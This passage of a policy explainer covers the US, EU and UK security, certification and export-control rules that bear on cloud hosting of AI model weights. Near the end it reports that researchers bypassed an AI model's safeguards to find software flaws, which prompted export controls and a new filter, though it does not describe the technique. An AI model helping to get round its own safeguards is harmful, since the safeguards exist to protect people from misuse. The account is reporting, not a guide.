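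Companies used to keep a list of known weaknesses with a planned repair date for each. FedRAMP found that companies mostly used these plans to leave weaknesses unrepaired for a long time, so it replaced the plans with a list of accepted weaknesses. The new list makes this practice explicit. It is one of the first documents a developer should ask for, because an accepted weakness in the remote consoles matters more to the safety of the weights than dozens of repaired ones elsewhere.

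The cloud provider might refuse to share its security reports with the AI developer. FedRAMP requires providers to give these reports to FedRAMP and their agency customers, but only recommends sharing them with other cloud companies that depend on the service. The developer therefore needs a right to the reports in its hosting contract. The contract should also require 120 days' notice before the provider drops its certification or moves to a lower class, because FedRAMP recommends that notice but doesn't require it.

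### Who had been certified by late 2026

The first full certifications under the new rules are recent. FedRAMP granted the first Class A certification on August 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. The first full Class C certification went to Perplexity, an AI search company, for a service that the Department of Agriculture and the General Services Administration can now use.

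FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reported seven Class A certifications by early November and no full certifications in Class B or D. Another 26 services had limited certifications from the pilot stage, including Google's Gemini for Government at Class B and OpenAI's ChatGPT at Class C. Nearly 100 products, some from Anthropic, were in the certification process.

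The final rules for Classes B and C added requirements, so a pilot certification is not equivalent to a full one. The Marketplace has labeled pilot certifications since October. A buyer who sees "20x Class C" in a sales presentation should look up whether the certification is pilot or full.

Class D has no full 20x route yet, so a company that needs it must use Rev5 with an agency sponsor. FedRAMP's September proposal would make Class D much stricter than Class C. A service would have to hold Class C for six months without corrective action, run on Class D infrastructure if it is cloud-hosted, and meet new indicators on foreign ownership. FedRAMP planned a pilot for at most ten companies, with applications in early December, but announced changes to that plan on November 16. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Update* (2026) reports that the pilot will now start in January 2027 and that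 this phase will last until at least June.

### The Pentagon's Impact Levels

The Pentagon adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's for the cloud services it uses. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a service and grants it a provisional authorization at one of four Impact Levels. The military office that wants the service then decides whether to authorize its use. The levels are numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the Pentagon merged levels 1 and 3 into others.

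| Impact Level | Information it is for | What changes for the host |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other material of low sensitivity | Little beyond FedRAMP's moderate baseline |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as technical data that the law protects | Additional Pentagon controls and limits on where the data may be |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
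| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Separate classified infrastructure and cleared staff |

The Pentagon's Impact Levels, like the old FedRAMP levels, don't convert into RAND's Security Levels. The Pentagon built them around FedRAMP's Low, Moderate and High labels, so a provider with one of FedRAMP's new classes should get written confirmation of which Impact Level that class supports.

Level 6 adds the most protection for the weights. The provider must run the service in approved facilities on a network cut off from the public internet, and its administrators must be US citizens with security clearances. This shuts out most attackers who rely on remote access and greatly reduces the number of people who can touch the servers. The rules exist to protect Secret information, but they also protect weights stored alongside it.

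The isolation also prevents a Level 6 server from reaching the developer's key service, which is outside the provider's cloud. Somebody has to run a second key service inside the classified network, which is a strong argument for the independent custodian suggested in the previous section. Updates have to go in through an approved transfer process. A failed drive can't go back to the developer for inspection, and the developer's uncleared engineers can't read the logs. The developer should settle these arrangements before the first copy of the weights goes in, because it will have very little control afterwards.

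Top Secret systems are outside the scale altogether, and intelligence agencies have their own approval process for them.

### What CMMC asks of contractors and their hosts

The customer in the example is a Pentagon contractor, not the Pentagon itself. Contractors' own systems come under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks whether companies protect the government information they receive.

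| CMMC level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, from NIST's SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that advanced attackers are likely to want | 24 more | The government, every three years |

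A cloud company doesn't usually need its own CMMC certificate, but if a contractor uses its service to store, process or transmit controlled information, the service must have FedRAMP's moderate authorization or meet an equivalent standard. The Pentagon interprets "equivalent" strictly and expects an independent assessor to confirm that the service meets the whole moderate baseline.

If a contractor's engineers paste a controlled drawing into the model, the developer's service processes controlled information, and both the developer and the cloud provider need to meet the cloud requirement. The requirement doesn't apply if the engineers use the model only for public job advertisements. A contractor that allows both uses needs a technical barrier between them, because employees in a hurry may ignore an instruction.

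CMMC protects information that contractors handle for the government, so, like FedRAMP, it does not normally cover a private developer's weights. It could cover them if the Pentagon paid the developer to train a version on controlled data.

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. The first began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on contractors' own assessments. The second was due on November 10, 2026, and would usually have required an outside assessment for contracts that involve controlled information, but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026.

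The suspension affects how contractors prove their security. Their duty to protect controlled information comes from an older contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which doesn't depend on the CMMC timetable. A large contractor can require outside certificates from its suppliers whatever the Pentagon does. The contractor in the example should therefore follow the clauses in each contract and stop using November 10, 2026 as a planning date. If it relies on its own assessment, it should keep the evidence in case it faces a False Claims Act lawsuit.

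### Section 1513 and the model itself

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense law orders the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. Unlike FedRAMP and CMMC, which focus on government information, it covers the AI itself and explicitly includes model weights. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI, so a cloud provider could have a direct duty to protect the weights as well as the data that customers send to the model.

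The framework must cover insider threats, supply-chain risks, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, monitoring and incident reporting. Congress wants the Pentagon to build on existing standards, including NIST's, and to apply the framework to companies through its purchasing rules. The neighboring section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own conduct and requires a department-wide policy on securing AI against attacks such as model tampering or extraction.

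President Trump signed the law on December 18, 2025, and Congress asked for a progress report on section 1513 by June 16, 2026. The framework binds a provider only when the Pentagon puts the standards into its purchasing regulations or a particular contract. Providers should check every new contract and renewal for such a clause, including those that come through the developer.

Executive Order 14409 and the national security memorandum NSPM-11, both from June 2026, don't change what section 1513 requires, because a president can't amend a law by order. A president can, however, tell officials which work to do first and how to use the discretion Congress gave them. Those instructions bind federal agencies and would apply to the provider through regulations and contracts, as the framework would.

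The scope of section 1513 will probably cause arguments in the example. The Pentagon's contractor buys access to the model, and it isn't obvious that the Pentagon has thereby "acquired" anything. If the Pentagon later buys access itself, the provider in Virginia would clearly be hosting covered weights, but a narrow reading would still leave out the eight copies in Frankfurt, because the Pentagon doesn't use them. The developer should avoid the argument by holding both sites to whatever standard the Pentagon sets, as far as German law allows.

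## Meeting European and British rules for cloud providers

European law binds the provider at the Frankfurt site whether or not its customers ask for compliance, unlike FedRAMP and CMMC. The European Union regulates cloud companies mainly because hospitals, power grids and banks depend on them, so its rules focus on keeping services running and customers' data safe. The developer in the example has to find out which of these rules also make its model weights harder to steal.

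| Law | What brings a provider under it | Who enforces it | Largest ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Offering cloud or data center services in the EU, usually with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover | An authority in one member state | National law must allow at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the largest providers |
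| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Serving banks; direct oversight only if the EU designates the provider as critical | One of three EU financial authorities, for critical providers | Daily payments of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Selling hardware or software in the EU | National product-safety authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
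| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Running a large enough data center in the UK, or selling cloud or managed services there | Ofcom for data centers, the Information Commissioner for the rest | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, in the bill as introduced |

### NIS2 at the Frankfurt site

NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), requires security measures in ten areas, including backups, encryption, access control and suppliers. A provider's directors must approve the measures and can be held liable if the company breaks the rules. Because these duties are broad, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies what they require of cloud companies, data centers and a few similar businesses. The regulation took effect on November 7, 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation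 Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. Among other things, it requires providers to keep an inventory of their assets and a directory of their direct suppliers, and to have administrators use separate accounts for administrative work.

These duties cover the weights, because NIS2 protects all the data in a provider's systems, whoever owns it. Under the implementing regulation, a cloud provider must report a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data in its service, even if the service never stops. The regulation also requires providers to report the theft of trade secrets, but that item covers only the provider's own secrets, and the weights belong to the developer. If an intruder copied a checkpoint from storage in Frankfurt, the provider would have to report the theft, whereas the same theft in Virginia might never be reported to FedRAMP.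 The landlord, as a data center operator, must report any compromise of physical access to the building. Member states want to simplify reporting, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but have not yet agreed on a final law with the European Parliament.

NIS2 is much weaker on the level of protection required. It requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk, without specifying which attackers they should stop. A provider that treats the weights as ordinary customer data could comply with defenses far below SL4. The developer should therefore tell the provider in writing what the weights are worth and who might want them. The provider would then find it hard to justify a risk assessment that ignored state attackers.

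A cloud provider with servers in Frankfurt may answer to an authority outside Germany. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* explains that only one member state has jurisdiction over a cloud or data center company, the one where the company has its main EU establishment. For a provider that makes its security decisions in Dublin, that is Ireland. If the provider rents space from a data center company that runs its business from Germany, that company answers to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Two authorities in two countries would then be responsible for the same server room, and each might assume that the other had checked its physical security.

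The landlord might also be unsupervised. An independent company with 45 staff and €8 million in turnover is normally too small to fall under NIS2, even if its technicians can reach eight full copies of the model. A medium-sized landlord is covered, but authorities usually investigate such companies only after they see signs of a problem. An assessor should ask both companies which authority they have registered with. If the landlord names none, that is a reason to write every physical control into the lease.

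### The German bank and DORA

DORA has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025. It makes the German bank responsible for the risks of the technology it buys. The bank must also keep a register of its technology suppliers, using the templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024). The bank buys from the developer, so under DORA the developer is the direct supplier and the cloud provider is a subcontractor.

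The bank's duties depend on how it uses the model. If its staff only use the model to edit marketing copy, the duties are fairly light. If the model screens payments for fraud, it probably supports a "critical or important function", and the register must include the subcontractors that the service depends on. The bank must also have the right to inspect and audit its supplier, and a plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own work. The developer can't honestly grant audit rights over the Frankfurt servers unless its hosting contract gives it those rights.

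A provider comes under direct EU oversight if the three European financial authorities designate it as critical. They consider how many financial companies rely on it for important functions and how easily those companies could replace it. They designated the first 19 companies in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data center landlords Equinix and Digital Realty.

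One of the authorities then becomes the company's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect data centers and recommend changes. A company that withholds information or obstructs an inspection is subject to the daily payments in the table. The recommendations are not binding, but if a provider ignores one, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. That is probably a more serious threat to a large cloud company than the payments.

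DORA covers the weights only as part of a service to a bank. The overseer's checks on security and physical access help protect them, but it has no reason to ask about a checkpoint that the bank never uses. Some of DORA's requirements even conflict with the developer's interests. The bank wants the service to survive a fire in Frankfurt, and the easiest way to do that is to add eight servers at another European site. That would raise the number of copies in the example from 53 to 61 and add another building to guard. It would be safer to fail over to spare capacity in Virginia, if the bank's rules allow its data to go there. If they don't, the developer could keep an encrypted copy at the second site and release the key only in an emergency.

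### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't treat an ordinary cloud service as a product, so it mostly affects cloud providers through the products they buy. From December 2027, companies that sell servers, firmware or network equipment in the EU will have to record the main software components in each product and fix security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Hypervisors and container runtimes, which isolate customers' programs from one another, belong to a stricter class that needs an outside assessment. Nvidia's flawed Container Toolkit was similar software.

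If the provider sells software that customers install, such as a backup program, it has a manufacturer's duties itself. The Act then also covers the cloud systems that the provider built for the program and that the program needs to work. It probably doesn't cover a server that the provider designs for its own data centers and never sells. Large cloud companies design many of their own servers, so the developer should still ask for the delivery and firmware tests described earlier.

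### C5 and SecNumCloud

None of these laws gives the provider a certificate to show the bank. German buyers often ask instead for a report under C5, a catalog of cloud security criteria from the Federal Office for Information Security. (The office is known by its German initials, BSI, but is unrelated to the British certification firm BSI.) French buyers with sensitive data may ask for SecNumCloud, a qualification from the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI.

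| | C5 | SecNumCloud |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | An accounting firm that the provider hires | An approved assessment firm, after which ANSSI itself decides |
| Evidence | Tests against 121 criteria in the 2020 edition; a type 2 report covers a stated period | Document reviews, site audits and technical tests against about 360 requirements |
| Result | A report that lists any deviations | A qualification for up to three years, with yearly checks |
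| Foreign ownership | No limit | At most 24% for one shareholder from outside the EU, and 39% for all of them together |
| Foreign law | The provider discloses which laws apply and how it handles official requests for data | The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, store data there and resist the reach of other countries' laws |

Both schemes protect the cloud customer's data, and the provider's customer in Frankfurt is the developer. The weights therefore count as customer data when an assessor tests the provider's service, which puts the developer in a much better position than under FedRAMP. C5 also requires a provider to tell customers when its staff have accessed their unencrypted data without prior consent. A developer would want nearly the same notice if a technician read a server's memory. A contract can waive the notice, so the developer should make sure that its own doesn't.

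The developer could also get a C5 report on its model service and show it to the bank. The bank would then be the customer, the weights would belong to the developer, and the report might contain little about theft of the model. Readers have to check whose service a report covers before drawing conclusions about the weights.

SecNumCloud goes further on foreign control. It excludes American-owned providers, however good their security, but lets providers that meet its ownership limits use American technology. S3NS, a French company controlled by Thales, runs Google's cloud software and qualified in December 2025. The ownership limits restrict who operates the service, so the buyer still depends on Google for the code.

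### Why the EU-wide scheme stalled

A single European certificate would spare providers from collecting national ones. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a first draft of such a scheme (EUCS) in December 2020. Later drafts added sovereignty rules modeled on the French ones. To be certified at the highest level, a provider would need European headquarters and protection from foreign law. France, Italy and Spain supported these rules, but the Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries objected. A draft of March 2024 dropped the rules, and providers would only have to disclose which countries' laws applied to them. This upset the countries that had supported the rules. The EU still hadn't adopted the scheme in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) said that work on it would resume.

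Supporters of sovereignty rules point out that technical security can't stop a lawful order. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from American companies under certain conditions. According to the German article *Cloud*, a University of Cologne legal opinion written for the German interior ministry concluded that this includes data in European data centers. Supporters also worry that a foreign government could make a provider switch off its service. Three non-European companies control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to the Commission, so few customers could move to another provider quickly.

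Opponents reply that the nationality of a provider's shareholders indicates little about how well it protects its servers, and that excluding American providers could leave customers with weaker or more expensive services. The Atlantic Council argues in *Cloudbusting* that governments should start with criteria that verifiably improve security rather than with location rules. It adds that policy debates often focus on keeping providers from accessing customers' data when they should focus on keeping attackers out.

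How much a European host protects model weights from US orders depends on who developed the model. US authorities can send an order directly to an American developer, so a European host removes very little of that risk. A European developer such as Mistral has more to gain, because an American host may be the only company through which a US order could reach its weights. In both cases, holding the encryption keys outside the provider's cloud helps, because the provider could then hand over a stored file only in encrypted form. Sovereignty rules would offer almost no protection against a criminal syndicate that bribes a technician.

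### High-risk suppliers and the revised Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, which would keep certification voluntary and add binding rules on suppliers. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes three stages in the original proposal. The EU first assesses the risks in a particular supply chain. The Commission may then designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, and finally list suppliers based in or controlled from that country. Companies covered by NIS2, including the provider, might have to stop using a listed supplier's components in "key ICT assets" and remove any already installed.

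The middle stage is now in doubt. In early December 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reported that member states had abandoned the power to designate countries, though action against individual suppliers would remain. The European Parliament must also agree to the final text, so the provider has no new duty yet.

Industry groups also want the power over suppliers narrowed. InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) describes a joint letter from associations of telecom, car, electricity and cloud companies. The associations want a documented risk assessment before any ban, and bans only where milder measures would fail. They would allow restrictions based on a supplier's identity only if the supplier can still access, update or influence a component after installation. They also warn that limits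 on AI equipment would raise data centers' costs and slow their growth.

Their test for components makes some sense for protecting weights. It would cover the company that writes the remote-console firmware, but it would miss a chip that somebody altered in the factory and never needed to contact again.

De Lara objects in *Securing Europe Without Sacrificing Regulatory Certainty* that terms such as "key ICT assets" are too vague for companies that buy equipment to last many years. The provider can limit its exposure by recording who made each component in the Frankfurt servers and how long it would take to replace. At the same time, it should plan how to erase old drives.

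### The planned Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026, the Commission moved the sovereignty dispute into a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. According to *Cloud*, the first level requires data to stay in European data centers, and the Commission expects it to suit 70 percent of government data. The second rules out a remote shutdown by a non-EU state. The third requires European headquarters, control and staff, and the fourth adds hardware requirements.

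A provider could declare its own conformity with level 1. For the other three levels, it would have to pay for an independent audit and then obtain recognition from a national authority, whose draft decision other member states could challenge. Under the draft rules, auditors may not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and their fee may not depend on the result. Read literally, the draft rules would also let a firm audit the same provider under them only once in ten years.

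An exception in Article 18 lets the Commission open level 3 to providers controlled by an approved foreign country. That country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or obey sanctions that European law doesn't recognize. The United States would probably struggle to meet those conditions if the Commission applied them strictly.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. IT Pro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports an estimate that it could cost €115 billion over ten years, while the Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for the study behind the €115 billion figure, which includes up to €80 billion in spillover costs for private companies. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) finds the proposal more likely to preserve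 the status quo than to help open European alternatives grow.

Negotiations are at an early stage. In a draft report presented on November 11, 2026, two members of the European Parliament warned of "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing" and called for accredited auditors and common standards, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development* (2026). The draft report isn't Parliament's final position. Since the Commission's text would apply only a year after it enters into force, the provider is unlikely to need an assurance level before 2028.

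The German bank is a private buyer, so the levels wouldn't bind it at first. But Article 31 would allow the Commission to extend the restrictions to sectors such as banking. A developer that now signs a five-year contract with the bank should include a clause on who pays if the Commission does so.

### The British bill

Britain is outside these EU rules and is updating its own. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not in force in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords planned to return to the bill on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Arzuaga's *A New Cyber Order* (2026) explains that the government will introduce many of the bill's duties through secondary legislation after final approval.

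British regulations from 2018 already cover cloud services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centers with a rated capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that Microsoft wants an exemption for data centers that only support an already regulated cloud service, to avoid two sets of duties for the same building.

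The bill would also cover medium and large managed service firms, which run or maintain other companies' computer systems. These firms matter for the security of model weights because they may hold administrator logins for many clients. The Information Commissioner would supervise them, and regulators could designate other important suppliers as critical, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. In August, *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the government had also floated a ban on buying from risky vendors.

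The power thresholds suit a law about essential services, but they don't reliably identify the data centres that hold valuable weights. A server with eight B200 GPUs draws at most about 14 kilowatts, so all 20 servers in the example would need less than 0.3 megawatts. The developer could put them in its own small building in Britain and stay far below both thresholds.

The reporting rules are more useful. They would cover serious breaches of a system's security even when the service keeps running, and providers would have to identify and inform customers likely to have been harmed. These should include any developer whose weights were on the system.

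Britain has a separate regime for banks, similar to DORA's oversight of critical providers. The Treasury designated four large cloud and technology companies as critical to the financial sector in July 2026 and has since added five suppliers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Regulators oversee only the services important to the financial system, so they would not normally oversee a model's training cluster.

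### Choosing a host for the bank

The German bank may still ask for a host that American authorities can't command. A European-controlled operator could run the eight Frankfurt servers on American cloud software, as S3NS does in France. The developer would have to trust a new company with its weights and check that company's staff, landlord and management plane from scratch. The developer should probably stay with the existing provider and the protections it has already chosen there, unless the bank's supervisor insists on European control.

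The developer should first request the provider's C5 report and check that it is a type 2 report covering the Frankfurt site, including the landlord's controls. A deviation in administrator access at Frankfurt would matter more than clean results everywhere else. If the report omits the landlord's controls, the developer needs a separate inspection of them before it sends the weights.

The bank will want to run audits too, but its auditors shouldn't need the model itself. They can watch a server restart with a dummy file, read the access logs and test the failover plan. If the bank's standard contract requires "unrestricted access" to systems, the developer should add that this excludes readable copies of the weights and the keys to decrypt them.

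## Hosting weights in another country under export controls

The Frankfurt site must also satisfy American law. Export controls restrict sending certain goods and technology abroad or sharing them with foreigners. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the main rules for commercial technology, the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter of an item controlled under these rules needs a license or an exception to the license requirement.

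### Three events, three permissions

Opening one foreign site can involve three separate exports.

Sending a 1 TB copy of the weights from Virginia to Frankfurt exports technology to Germany, even if the file travels by cable. Sending it on from Frankfurt to a third country is a "reexport", which can need its own permission.

The second is the shipment of chips. Whether the provider needs a license for its GPUs depends on the chip, the country, the recipient and the intended use.

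The third is access by a foreign person, which can count as an export even if the weights stay in Virginia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If one of the developer's 60 engineers is a German citizen on a work visa, letting her open a checkpoint could be an export to Germany. A German colleague with permanent US residence isn't a foreign person under these rules.

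Permission for one event doesn't cover the others, so a provider may truthfully call its foreign data center "licensed" when the license covers only the chips.

### The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

The US government wrote detailed export conditions for model weights in January 2025, but withdrew them before any data center had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This threshold would have risen as open models improved, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model.

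The rule required a license to send covered weights anywhere in the world, but made a large exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies, including Germany. These companies could hold the weights anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, such as China, if the site met three sets of security conditions. Their permanent employees could also work with the weights without a deemed-export license. Applications from companies based elsewhere faced a presumption of denial.

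The rule also had a program for approving data center operators to receive chips, which added conditions on suppliers and owners.

| Area | What the rule required | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | No windows around the servers; guards patrolling at all hours, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response | Sites holding weights under the exception, and approved operators |
| Digital | Weights on devices that no other organization uses; usage logs; a limit on the output of every interface | The same |
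| Staff | Vetting for unescorted access, excluding anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country; an insider-threat program | The same |
| Supply chain | No dependence on advanced chips or network equipment from embargoed countries; a record of who held each chip in transit | Approved operators only |
| Ownership | No control or influence from embargoed countries; reports of even small investments from them | Approved operators only |

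Under the rule, a site had to meet the requirements associated with FedRAMP High and nine additional NIST controls, and an independent assessor had to attest to this every year. The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and have experience certifying a service at the High level. The rule also told operators to rate the weights as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which closed the gap FedRAMP leaves around model theft. However, the nine controls didn't include AC-3(2), which requires two-person approval.

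The output condition was looser than RAND's. An operator had to determine the output rate each interface needed for legitimate work and cap it there. If the weights could leak within six months at that rate, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as a service that only answers prompts. For the example's 1 TB file, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes, or 16,000 tokens, a second. This is 40 times the total RAND suggests for SL4, and a narrow enough interface could exceed the threshold.

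Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet the security conditions, according to Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The security conditions are useful as one government's view of what protection weights need, but nobody knows how well they would have worked.

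### What replaced it

The bureau had not formally removed the rule from the regulations by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). It sent a successor rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the bureau should have submitted to Congress.

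In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expect the decision to have little practical effect because the audit office can't force the bureau to enforce anything. A developer can reasonably rely on non-enforcement for now, but it should record why it thought each transfer was lawful, since a later administration could disagree.

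Older controls on chips still apply. On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country, even if the chips go to a data center in Germany.

Renting out computing power can also require a license. Under a May 2025 policy statement, described in Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule*, a license may be necessary when someone uses advanced chips, including rented ones, to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an embargoed country. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* advises data center operators to keep checking their obligations as they add customers and capacity. A customer's parent company, like a supplier's, can change after the first check.

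### American data centers in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is the most important test of these controls outside the traditional allies. American and Emirati companies are building a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt site. Until July 2026, American companies needed individual licenses for the chips, which could take months to obtain.

On July 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains the United States' closest export-control partners. Exporters still need a license to send the most advanced AI chips to anyone there without specific approval (EnterpriseAM, *Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). The approved companies are the Emirati AI group G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies, which include Amazon and xAI, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips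 and military equipment* (2026).

| Operator of the UAE site | Does it need a license for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| One of the eight American companies | No |
| G42 or Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Any other company | Yes, unless it gets approval |

G42 and Core42 will lose their status in April unless they become "U.S. companies" or the bureau renews it. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they didn't know what becoming a US company would involve. It could mean anything from registering in an American state to selling a majority stake.

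Even after approval, the separate restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to verify that the recipient and all end users are approved for the particular exception claimed. A provider that got some of its chips under an earlier license should also check whether that license's conditions still apply.

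Much of the verification depends on the operators. In February 2026 G42 announced a voluntary framework that would track chips cryptographically and verify who uses them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). At that point G42 had only announced that it intended to build the system. In July Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company would keep its "regulated technology environment", which grew out of an agreement between the two governments. He said it covers both the physical diversion of chips and access to the systems (The National, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

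Neither man mentioned the yearly tests by an accredited assessor that the diffusion rule would have required. Tracking chips would also do little to protect weights. It can confirm that all 64 GPUs in eight servers are still in Abu Dhabi, but someone could copy the weights from those servers without moving a chip. A developer considering such a site would need its own tests of access, keys and outgoing data.

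### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, as stated in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

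The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic said weaker public models could find the same flaws.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
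- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a license because an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

Neither ground fit the letter well. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. The letter also treated using a model remotely as receiving it, although the bureau had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

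The government's best reply is that remote users can copy much of a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Someone can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The critics' reading of the existing rules is better, at least for people who only send prompts. But letting an engineer open the weights file probably does release technology.

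Legal objections couldn't keep the service running. A developer with 90 minutes has no time to challenge an order in court, and an Anthropic customer didn't sue until June 23.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and public access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases.

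### Why Anthropic shut out everybody

The directive applied only to foreign persons, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An online account typically contains an email address, payment details and a rough location, none of which establishes citizenship. A German visiting Virginia, for example, looks like an American customer. Even a passport doesn't show whether the restriction applies, because permanent residents are exempt. With a business account, the developer may know which company is paying but not which employee is using the model. If customers buy the model through a cloud provider's storefront, the provider may have the only useful records.

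The June 26 exemption avoided the problem by approving organizations instead of individuals. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's account describes better filters but no identity checks, so the company may be no better able to sort users by nationality than before.

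A provider with months to prepare could still collect identity documents, as banks do, but this would greatly reduce privacy on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

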